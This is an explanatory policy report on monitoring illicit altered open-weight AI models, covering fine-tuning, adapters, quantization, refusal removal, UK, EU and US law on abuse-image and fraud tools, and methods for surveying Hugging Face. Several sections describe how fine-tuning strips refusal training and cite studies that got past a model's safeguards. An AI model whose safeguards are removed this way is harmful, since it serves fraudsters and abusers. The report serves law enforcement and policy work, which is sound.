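# Monitoring illicit AI model development outside the major labs

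## What illicit model development is and who can watch it

Illicit AI model development is the illegal making, altering or supplying of AI models, mostly by people outside the companies that built the original models. An illicit model here means one that local law forbids people to make, hold, supply or use. Britain, for instance, has written an offence for AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model that only breaks a website's rules is not illicit in this sense. Training a capable model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so illicit developers usually start from a model that someone else has published.

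### Weights, alterations and copies

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model responds as its developer intends. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models only through a website or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. The standard definition of open source also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included one.

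Fine-tuning is the usual way to alter a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines it as further training, typically on a much smaller dataset and often to bring out a specific ability. Hospitals and banks do this lawfully. Fine-tuning can rewrite the whole model or produce an adapter, a small add-on file that changes the model's behaviour when the two run together. One block of weights in a mid-sized model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. LoRA, the common type of adapter, leaves that grid unchanged and stores two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original, so adapters are quick to make and easy to share.

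Compression, which engineers call quantization, stores each weight less precisely. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version loses some quality but fits on an ordinary laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied five years of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It found that compression had grown fivefold and that a new group of intermediaries had emerged who compress and adapt other people's models.

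Where the model runs matters as much as what it is. Each request to a hosted model goes to a server whose operator can log it, filter it or close the user's account. When someone runs a model locally, no outside operator receives the requests, and the model works without an internet connection.

### Why the large labs' safeguards do not reach altered models

AI companies protect closed models by training them to refuse harmful requests and by surrounding them with filters, monitoring and the power to ban users. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these outside protections require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer also cannot recall a model after people have copied it.

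Refusal training does carry over when a model's weights are copied, but it is weak protection against someone who holds the weights. Research that Williams and colleagues review shows that fine-tuning can undo it at low cost while leaving most of the model's abilities intact, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. An uncensored model is one that someone has deliberately changed so that it no longer refuses. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt worded to get a forbidden answer out of an intact model. A company can patch its hosted model against a jailbreak, but it can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

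GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, shows the difficulty. Baptista and Chen reported in a news story on the launch that Z.ai had built in safeguards including filters for dangerous prompts, checks on what the model does and refusal training, but that critics thought these were harder to enforce after release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, as they describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. But AISI, which sells no products, also found that the safeguards on two earlier Chinese open-weight models barely hindered its hacking tests.

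### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing a model's refusals leaves its capabilities roughly unchanged. A criminal can therefore hope to get a model about as capable as the best open-weight models. Researchers usually express the capability of those models as a lag behind closed models.

The newest general estimate puts open-weight models about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until a stronger open model comes out, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. An average over a longer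 period varies less, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. AISI measured it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reached that figure for GLM-5.3 in October. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

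The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the three-month figure understates the lag, and a police unit should probably plan on half a year of warning, with less for some skills.

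A model half a year behind the leading models is still very capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

But most altered models are much smaller than GLM-5.3. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security firm, found that 41% of the altered models and copies it identified had between three and eight billion weights, a size that suits home computers. A better guide to models of this size is Epoch AI's August 2025 finding, in *Open-weight models*, that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Fine-tuning can then narrow the gap on a chosen task. Williams and colleagues cite research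 in which most such improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. A small model trained hard for one kind of fraud may therefore be better at it than one would expect from its general scores.

### One model from alteration to use

Larch is a hypothetical model that someone makes by altering an eight-billion-parameter open-weight model, in order to sell a tool that writes fraudulent messages.

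To alter an open model, the maker first downloads the original. The model-sharing platform can record the time, the network address and perhaps an account name, but this is a poor lead because so many people download these models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted more than two billion downloads of the main open language models by March 2026. If the maker then works on a home computer, nobody sees the alteration. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026), an NPR story, the chief executive of an AI security company says that an approximately $400 laptop is enough to do this.

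A maker who rents computing power leaves more evidence. The hosting provider, which owns the machines, has a customer record, a bill and a log of hours used. The customer record is more useful if the provider verified the customer's identity. The payment firm can see that money went to a computing company, but not what the computing was for. The AI company that published the original model sees nothing unless the maker fine-tunes it through that company's own hosted service, in which case the company has both the account and the training data.

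**Hosting.** If Larch's maker uploads it to a model-sharing platform, the platform has the file, the uploader's account and the upload history. Outsiders can read the public page, which often has a tag naming the parent model. Lambert and Brand use that tag to trace families of models, but repackaged copies often lack it. 10a Labs, for example, could not establish the parent of about 6% of its entries.

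The maker may instead keep the file private and run Larch on a rented server, selling access by the month. The platform then can't see it, and the best evidence is the hosting provider's records of the customer's payments and steady traffic. Police can get those records from a cooperative provider with the right legal order. A bulletproof host, which knowingly leases servers to criminals, will ignore the request, and police may have to seize the machines to get any evidence.

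**Distribution.** Once Larch is public, it is soon copied by redistributors, people who compress other people's models and publish them again without asking. 10a Labs identified at least a thousand makers of uncensored models and about as many redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed. The platform and researchers can see each copy, but the copies are under other names, and removing the original leaves them in place. When one prolific redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its models survived elsewhere.

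A private sale leaves different evidence: an advertisement on a forum, messages between buyer and seller, and a payment. Police or researchers with access to the forum can read the advertisement. A payment firm or cryptocurrency exchange that handles the payment may be able to identify one of the parties. If a buyer hands the file to a friend on a memory stick, there is no record of the transfer.

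**Use.** Customers of a hosted Larch leave requests on its server, and those logs could be the best evidence in the case if police get them before the operator deletes them. Someone who runs Larch at home leaves traces only on that computer and in the model's output, such as a fraudulent message in a victim's inbox. The message seldom shows which model wrote it. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of concrete harm from modified models, and suggest this may be partly because the link is hard to prove. Download counts are a poor measure of use because, as Lambert and Brand note, automated systems inflate them and a large deployment can begin with a single download.

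The chain of illicit model development is most visible in the middle, where platforms host files and services run on rented servers, and nearly invisible at both ends. Even the visible records are held by separate companies under separate laws, and no public body is responsible for combining them. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models for cyber risk does not so far cover open models.

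### Criminal services, abusive image communities and hobbyists

At least three groups alter models, for different reasons, though public debate often treats them as one. A monitoring unit that confuses them will waste its time or harass people who have broken no law.

Criminal services that sell AI tools for profit have to advertise and take payment, which exposes them. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a survey of evidence by an international panel of experts, found that underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The models behind such tools may be ordinary. The malicious tools that 10a Labs describes ran on existing uncensored models, with the criminal purpose added in the software around them, so examining the model file alone would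 not have revealed that purpose.

Members of communities that share abusive image models fine-tune image generators, or make adapters for them, to produce CSAM or sexual images of real people, then exchange the resulting files, possibly for free. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that several image models have already been fine-tuned to generate illegal content. There is little public evidence on how these groups work, partly because researchers cannot lawfully collect much of the material. Artists use the same kinds of adapter to imitate a drawing style, so investigators cannot identify abusive adapters by their file format.

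Hobbyists who publish uncensored models generally have no criminal aim, and in most places having or sharing such a model is not in itself a crime. One toolmaker told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, and that this stifles thought. Security and counter-terrorism researchers told NPR that models without refusals have legitimate uses, such as testing defences or simulating a possible attack. 10a Labs also found a lawful business that had commissioned an uncensored model from an independent developer and openly sold access to it.

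But hobbyists also supply criminals. A user on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a hobbyist's tool, according to the same NPR story on Michigan Public. 10a Labs found applications built on uncensored models and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, though a single AI classifier sorted them and no human checked its accuracy. Watching the shared supply makes sense because all these users draw on it. Closing it would also hurt lawful users, which is a reason to aim enforcement at a criminal service or an unlawful file rather than at uncensored models as a class.

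### Why botnets and dark markets serve as precedents

A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely, often to send spam or flood websites with traffic. Police and technology companies fight botnets by seizing the servers and web addresses the operator uses to send commands.

A dark market is a website where sellers offer drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods, usually for cryptocurrency. Users can reach it only through software that hides their locations. Police have infiltrated such markets, seized their servers and arrested their operators.

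Both are useful precedents. Like a hosted Larch, they depend on servers, payments and customers spread over several countries, and researchers have measured what happened after police closed them. The comparison fits commercial criminal services best. It fits shared model files less well, because the operator of a botnet loses control of it when police cut off its command server, while a downloaded model has no such server.

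## Deciding which models are unlawful

Police need an offence before they can seize a suspect's records or arrest anyone, even if a model looks dangerous. A tool offence makes it a crime to make, hold or supply the model itself. An act offence punishes what someone does with a model, such as defrauding a victim, and leaves the model lawful. Most criminal law that applies to AI consists of act offences, but Britain created two tool offences for image generators in a single statute in 2026, and the EU is adding its own.

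### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

Section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, inserted by section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or alter a "thing" for the purpose of producing child sexual abuse images or helping to produce them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers both an adapter file and a website that runs a model for customers without giving them the file.

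The offence covers only models "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images. A general image generator that could produce such images if misused falls outside it, because nobody made it for that purpose. The government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 confirms that the offence targets people who optimise models to produce CSAM and "will not criminalise AI developers". But section 46A has no test for deciding what a model is for. Prosecutors will probably rely on the training images, the file's name and description, sample outputs and the maker's messages to buyers.

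The law provides several defences, which the defendant has to prove. Someone who received a generator without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who possessed or supplied a generator has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The person who made the generator can't use this second defence. It matters to redistributors, who may copy hundreds of files automatically without looking at them, but they will find it hard to use after someone has warned them about a file.

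There are also defences for the intelligence agencies, for the communications regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An analyst at a charity or a model-sharing platform could use the crime-prevention defence, but only by proving in court that they acted for that purpose, which is an uncomfortable basis for routine work. Section 46A has no general defence for research, but the Act lets a minister permit chosen organisations to hold such models for testing.

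A company that hosts a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it, or blocks access to it, on finding out. The definition of an internet service provider covers model-sharing platforms as well as server rental firms. The statutory section doesn't require hosts to search their storage, so a host that never looks may stay protected. Once a monitoring body sends a clear notice, the host knows about the file and has to act promptly to keep its protection. The notice should identify the exact file and explain why it is a generator, and the monitoring body should keep proof of delivery.

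Parliament has passed section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but it was not yet in force in August 2026, when the official text still marked it as prospective. Under the Act, it takes effect only when a minister makes regulations to start it. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's justice department will choose the start dates for their own versions. The Scottish version covers only realistic images, while the other two also cover drawings and cartoons.

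Investigators therefore need to check for a commencement order before they rely on section 46A. Without one, a maker can't be charged under that section. Making an adapter before the start date will not become a crime afterwards, but keeping it after that date will be a crime. In the meantime, police can charge people over the images because, according to the factsheet, making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal.

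### Nudification tools

The second British tool offence, section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers tools, often called nudification tools, that create fake intimate images of adults. Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply one carries up to three years in prison. The Home Office published its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

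Section 99 differs from section 72 in ways that affect enforcement. It covers a tool if a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for creating such images, so a seller can't escape liability by labelling an obvious nudification tool "for artistic use". It also provides a defence for people who took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. A hosted service might meet that standard by verifying who is in each photograph, but it is hard to see which steps would be enough for someone who publishes an adapter for download.

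Finally, it is not an offence to possess a nudification adapter. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, has been a crime since 6 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026. Sharing one was already a crime under the Online Safety Act 2023, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains. Police who find an adapter on a suspect's laptop can trace the supplier, but they can charge the suspect only if they also find an image or a request for one.

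### The European Union

The EU is moving in the same direction by two routes. In June 2026 its negotiators agreed on a new directive on child sexual abuse. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) says the directive updates definitions, penalties and time limits for prosecution. According to The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026), designing or adapting AI systems to produce CSAM will be punishable by up to two years in prison, as will acquiring, possessing or disseminating such systems. The offence is close in scope to section 46A but carries a lower maximum sentence. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* reports that the deal also exempts hotlines from criminal liability.

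Each member state bound by a directive has to write the offence into its own criminal law, usually over about two years. Until then, investigators can use only existing national law. Denmark does not have to add the offence, because it has an opt-out from EU criminal-law directives.

The other route is the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which regulates companies and punishes them mostly with fines. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to amend it to ban nudification apps and the creation of CSAM with AI systems, and planned to adopt the changes before 2 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Verbot für sexualisierte Deepfake-KI bekommt grünes Licht* (2026) reported that the ban was approved on 29 June. The ban helps regulators act against a company that offers such an app in Europe, but it is much less useful against an anonymous person who has a model file and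 no business to fine.

### What the law requires of people who modify models

The AI Act also requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too, but only if the modification is large. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a modification is large enough if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

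Larch, the hypothetical fraud model, shows how high that is. Suppose its parent has eight billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per weight per token:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ calculations

The threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. If Larch's maker fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, this takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the maker would have to train on about five trillion tokens.

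So the duties apply to almost no one who makes illicit models. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small businesses the paperwork of a large AI company, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because a modification that needs little computing can remove a model's refusals. California's 2025 law on frontier models doesn't cover Larch either, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, over a hundred times as many as Larch's parent needed. Britain has no comparable duties for people who modify models.

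A lower threshold would probably not help much. It would bring in thousands of hospitals, banks and hobbyists, and criminals would ignore it.

### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent of section 46A and instead punishes people for images. It is a federal crime to make, distribute or possess CSAM, including computer-made images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child and images altered to show an identifiable child. For images of fictional children, prosecutors rely largely on obscenity law, because the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed on constitutional grounds a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. The government appealed the dismissal.

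The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it does not ban the tools used to generate them. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers breaking into computers, and the wire fraud law covers cheating people. Someone who supplies a tool can be guilty of aiding those crimes, but prosecutors have to prove that the supplier knew about the crime and meant to help.

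Some states go further. In 2025, Tennessee made it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. California allows lawsuits against people who knowingly help nudification services to operate. An American investigation may therefore depend on which state the suspect lives in, and Britain may request help with conduct that isn't a crime in that state.

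### Five invented cases

The table gives the likely result for five models in late 2026. The EU column is the least certain, because much depends on national law.

| Model | England and Wales | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on abuse images | Crime to make, hold or supply once section 72 starts; training images already criminal | Crime once member states apply the new directive; training images already criminal | No federal offence for the file; training images criminal; tool banned in Tennessee |
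| Nudification adapter | Crime to make or supply; lawful to hold | AI Act ban on apps; criminal law varies | Generally lawful to make or hold; crime to publish the images |
| General uncensored text model | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Larch, sold for phishing | Crime to make, supply or hold for fraud | Crime if made for certain payment frauds; otherwise varies | Seller guilty if knowingly helping a fraud |
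| Model tuned on dangerous biology data | Lawful unless terrorism law applies | Lawful unless meant for terrorism | Lawful unless meant for a violent crime |

**The abuse-image adapter.** In every jurisdiction in the table, the easiest charge against the maker may concern the illegal images needed to train the adapter, rather than the adapter itself. A buyer who has the adapter but no images is harder to prosecute. American prosecutors could argue that the adapter meets the federal definition of an image, which includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That argument is weak because an adapter usually doesn't contain particular pictures that someone could recover, although it would be stronger if the adapter reliably reproduced one of its training images.

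The EU ban fits a company's nudification app better than a nudification adapter file on its own. If the maker tuned the adapter to produce images of children, investigators should treat it as an abuse-image generator instead.

Suppose someone makes an **uncensored text model** by removing its refusals, with no particular crime in mind. If a user then writes blackmail letters with it, the user is guilty of blackmail but the maker is not. Even Britain's fairly broad law on assisting crime requires the maker at least to believe that an offence will be committed and that their own act will assist it. Being vaguely aware that a stranger might misuse the model isn't enough. Uncensored text models are the most common kind of altered model, and a monitoring body has no power over them beyond reading what is public.

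Britain already has an offence suited to AI models built for fraud. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud. An article can be a program or data. In 2025 a court jailed Ollie Holman, a student who sold ready-made phishing websites, for seven years after he admitted offences that included this one. Nothing suggests that the courts would treat an AI model differently.

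The wording matters if Larch's seller merely rents out someone else's uncensored model with a fraud-writing program around it, a setup that 10a Labs described in malicious tools. The service would then be the unlawful article and the model inside it would still be lawful, so a warrant that named only the model file would not cover the evidence.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a text model on research about making viruses spread more easily and publishes it. Laws on biological weapons cover germs, toxins and the equipment to deliver them, but not models. British terrorism law forbids instructing people in making biological weapons, including by making the instruction generally available, but it's unclear whether publishing a model counts as instruction. A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving that their purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism. American law forbids distributing information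 on making weapons of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient does.

In most circumstances, neither a vaccine researcher nor a careless hobbyist would commit a crime by publishing this model. It could do the most harm of the five, yet police can do very little about it until somebody misuses it. This looks like the biggest gap in the law, but it is also the hardest to close without criminalizing ordinary biology research.

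### Should the tool be a crime, or only the act?

Supporters of tool offences argue that if authorities wait until someone uses the tool, they often act too late or never see the use. When people run models at home, the sale or upload may be the last chance to intervene. The harm can also begin before anyone uses the file. The British factsheet describes a web page that linked to models made to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks CSAM online, found the page. In *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive on child* (2026), the foundation welcomed the EU deal for closing gaps that offenders had exploited.

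Critics object that most tools have lawful uses. This objection is weak for an adapter built to make abuse images, which has almost no lawful use outside crime detection. It is stronger for nudification tools, since adults can consent to having nude images made of them, and stronger still for a phishing model, which a security firm might use to train a client's staff. It seems decisive for general uncensored models, because so many of their users are doing nothing wrong.

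Germany had this argument over hacking tools when a 2007 law made it a crime to supply programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. Security researchers feared that the law would ban the software they used to test their clients' systems. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint in 2009, reasoning that the law covered only programs developed or altered with criminal use in mind, not every program suitable for crime. The ruling removed much of the legal risk, but some developers had already moved their work abroad. A legislature drafting a similar offence for AI should write this limit into the law's text.

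Under a purpose test, the main thing to prove is intent, which is difficult when the maker is anonymous and the file is a grid of numbers. The reasonable-person test in section 99 eases this problem by letting a jury judge from the circumstances. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) explains the clause in those terms. The drawback is that someone can be convicted because of how a tool looks to others, whatever they intended. That seems acceptable when a seller advertises what the tool does. It is more worrying for a developer whose general-purpose editing tool becomes popular with people who misuse it, and that developer's best protection would be a record of steps taken to prevent abuse.

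Researchers have a better complaint about section 46A, which requires an academic who wants to measure how easily an abuse adapter works to fit the study under crime prevention or get a minister's permission. By contrast, the same Act's Scottish offence of possessing a written guide to child abuse has a defence of "legitimate reason". The government could reply that such a defence would invite collectors to pose as researchers. That is a fair worry with this material, but it would be a poor reason to leave researchers exposed to prosecution over less extreme tools.

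Free speech is mainly an American objection. American courts have treated computer code as speech, but whether model weights count too is unsettled. Speech protection doesn't rule out every tool offence, however. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. An American offence limited to models specifically designed to produce CSAM could probably survive on similar reasoning. A ban on models that merely lack refusals would be much harder to defend, because its whole aim would be to control what a model can write.

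## Surveying public model-sharing sites

Public model-sharing sites are the easiest part of the supply chain for a monitoring body to watch, because doing so requires no warrant, informant or undercover account. A running census is a list of altered models on those sites that analysts update on a schedule to track which models are new, which have gone and who is publishing. Most entries will be lawful uncensored text models, so inclusion is not evidence of a crime.

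### How to build a running census

The most thorough way to start is to copy the public record of every model on a site. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, did this for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The site returns at most 1,000 models per list, so they paged through list after list to collect each model's name, tags, date and download count, then requested the description pages one at a time. The full copy took up about 10 gigabytes, or 500 megabytes without the descriptions. A small police unit could store a copy every week, so that when analysts learn a new slang term, they can search the old copies for it too.

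The next step is to search for words that makers use to advertise that a model lacks safeguards. 10a Labs used 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese. But a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no description page, and descriptions tended to get shorter and more formulaic as people adapted one another's models. A word search therefore works better on original models than on adaptations of them.

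Analysts can also collect everything that known producers publish, as 10a Labs did for 15 prolific producers. This helps catch models with uninformative names, but it biases the list towards accounts that analysts already know about.

Analysts can also find uncensored models by using the tags that name each model's parent to build family trees. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. If one model in a tree is uncensored, analysts can check all its descendants, including those whose descriptions don't mention safeguards. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies from the families they trace because the copies would inflate their figures, but a census of uncensored models has to include them because many people run them.

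Uploaders often leave the fields for licence and method of alteration blank. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of these entries were empty. The paper's program guesses the missing entries from a model's tags and from the names of the settings in its configuration file, which tells software how to load the model. With the guesses filled in, the number of family lines the researchers could trace by method of alteration rose from about 32,000 to 132,000.

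This would help less with uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of them, and only 5,294 came with a configuration file. The program also predicts how a model was derived, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Analysts who need proof of ancestry have to compare the model files directly.

A census of models needs to be repeated, because a single one misses models that people deleted before it began. It therefore undercounts uploads in earlier months and makes growth look steeper than it was. Download counts also need to be recorded repeatedly, because Hugging Face publishes only totals for the past month and for all time. Lambert and Brand save these totals every day and subtract each day's from the next day's.

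Creation dates can also be misleading. Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every older model. Lin and colleagues report that the first 36 uncensored models appeared on 2 March 2022, which is almost certainly an artefact of that decision.

**Sorting and checking.** Software has to do most of the sorting, but people should check a random sample of its decisions. Two readers label each entry separately and then compare their labels. The readers who labelled models for Lin and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample should include entries that the software rejected, because checking only the accepted ones can't reveal what it missed.

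### What 10a Labs found

10a Labs published the most recent large survey in September 2026, covering models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Its searches and crawls found 17,727 candidate repositories, pages that usually hold one model's files. A commercial language model then sorted them in a single pass. It rejected 5,367 as irrelevant and divided the other 12,360 into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

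That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies, whereas 61% of producers had published only one model.

Output rose after November 2025, when a developer released a tool that automates the removal of refusals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

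The tool probably explains most of this rise. It accounted for around 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout, people using other methods were still making about 155 a month, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of the remaining growth may be real, and some may reflect deletions of older models, because 10a Labs dated each model by its upload and could count only those still online. The NPR story on uncensored models also reports growth, with Hugging Face listing more than 6,000 models altered by one common method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

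10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for applications built on uncensored models. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37% of these, and security tools and document processors made up 16% each. The classifier labelled 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

The 25% figure should be treated with caution. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub repositories, of which 229 were applications that used uncensored models. They judged only 14 of those, about 6%, to be designed for malicious services, and all 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies defined malice differently and covered different periods, so neither figure shows that the other is wrong. But a classifier may well mistake a boastful project description for an accurate one, and anyone quoting the 25% in a policy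 paper should say how 10a Labs got it.

Throughout the survey, no human checked the classifier's decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure its precision (the share of flagged entries that are correct) or its recall (the share of relevant entries that it flags). The classifier rejected 30.3% of candidates, which indicates how noisy the search was but not how often the classifier was wrong.

Two other studies give some idea of the likely error. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared five language models' classifications of 300 chatbot responses with a human reading. Exact agreement ranged from 57% to 99%, depending on the model. The model that 10a Labs used did best, which is encouraging, but recognising a refusal is probably easier than telling from a sparse description whether someone has altered a model. When Lin and colleagues gave descriptions to a different language model,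 its precision was 88% and its recall 85%. At that precision, about one entry in eight on the 10a Labs list would be wrong.

10a Labs could have settled much of this with less than 70 hours of work. A human check of 400 random entries, at ten minutes each, would estimate precision to within about five percentage points.

### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues used a more elaborate method to identify their 11,598 models. They began with 17,104 candidates, most of them from keyword searches, and built a graph linking each model to its parent models and training data. Software turned each entry's description and recorded ancestry into a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network then combined each entry's numbers with those of its neighbours in the graph, learning how much weight to give each neighbour, and estimated the probability that each model was uncensored. A model with an uninformative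 description can still score highly if its parent is uncensored and its training data is toxic.

The network learned from 1,218 models known to be uncensored, 1,218 known to have safeguards and 171 datasets. Across models and datasets, its average precision was 95% and its recall 94%, compared with 60% and 65% for keyword matching. Its accuracy on new uploads is probably lower, because the researchers chose test cases whose descriptions made the answer clear, and the network used those same descriptions. It misclassified, for example, a safeguarded model whose developer had warned of unpredictable output.

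The researchers also put 55 harmful requests to 84 models that the network had labelled uncensored and 22 that it had labelled safe. On average, the models labelled uncensored answered 69% of the requests, and those labelled safe answered 23%. This is good evidence that the labels reflect a real difference in behaviour.

Sokhansanj used a simpler method, filtering by 18 keywords and then by rules that removed everything except text-generating models. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The process did not test whether each model lacked safeguards, and two of the keywords were spellings of "role-play", which could describe an ordinary model. Sokhansanj ran 20 of the models, which complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. But those 20 were chosen partly because they looked modified, so the result can't be used to estimate how many of the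 8,608 are modified.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Models counted, with copies | 12,182 | 11,598 | 8,608 |
| Compressed copies | 67% | 75% | 47.5% |
| Method of sorting | One pass by a language model | Graph learning | Keywords and rules |
| Check on the labels | None | Human-labelled test set; 106 models run | 20 models run |

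The studies also count different things. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards. Their most downloaded entry is one of these, a developer's own base model with about 20 million downloads. 10a Labs counts only models that someone deliberately altered, and only from 2024 onwards.

The two totals are close once compressed copies are excluded. Lin and colleagues listed about 2,950 models by July 2025. 10a Labs listed about 4,000 by March 2026, but only about 2,500 remain after removing the roughly 1,500 that date from after October 2025. The lists may still contain different models, so a monitoring body should compare them entry by entry. The overlap would also help it estimate how many models both had missed.

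### How false alarms use up analysts' time

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 uploads are of interest, and a classifier flags 94% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000. It would flag 940 uploads correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about 84% of its flags would be false alarms.

Hits: 1,000 × 0.94 = 940

False alarms: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

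Review time: (940 + 4,950) × 10 minutes ≈ 980 hours

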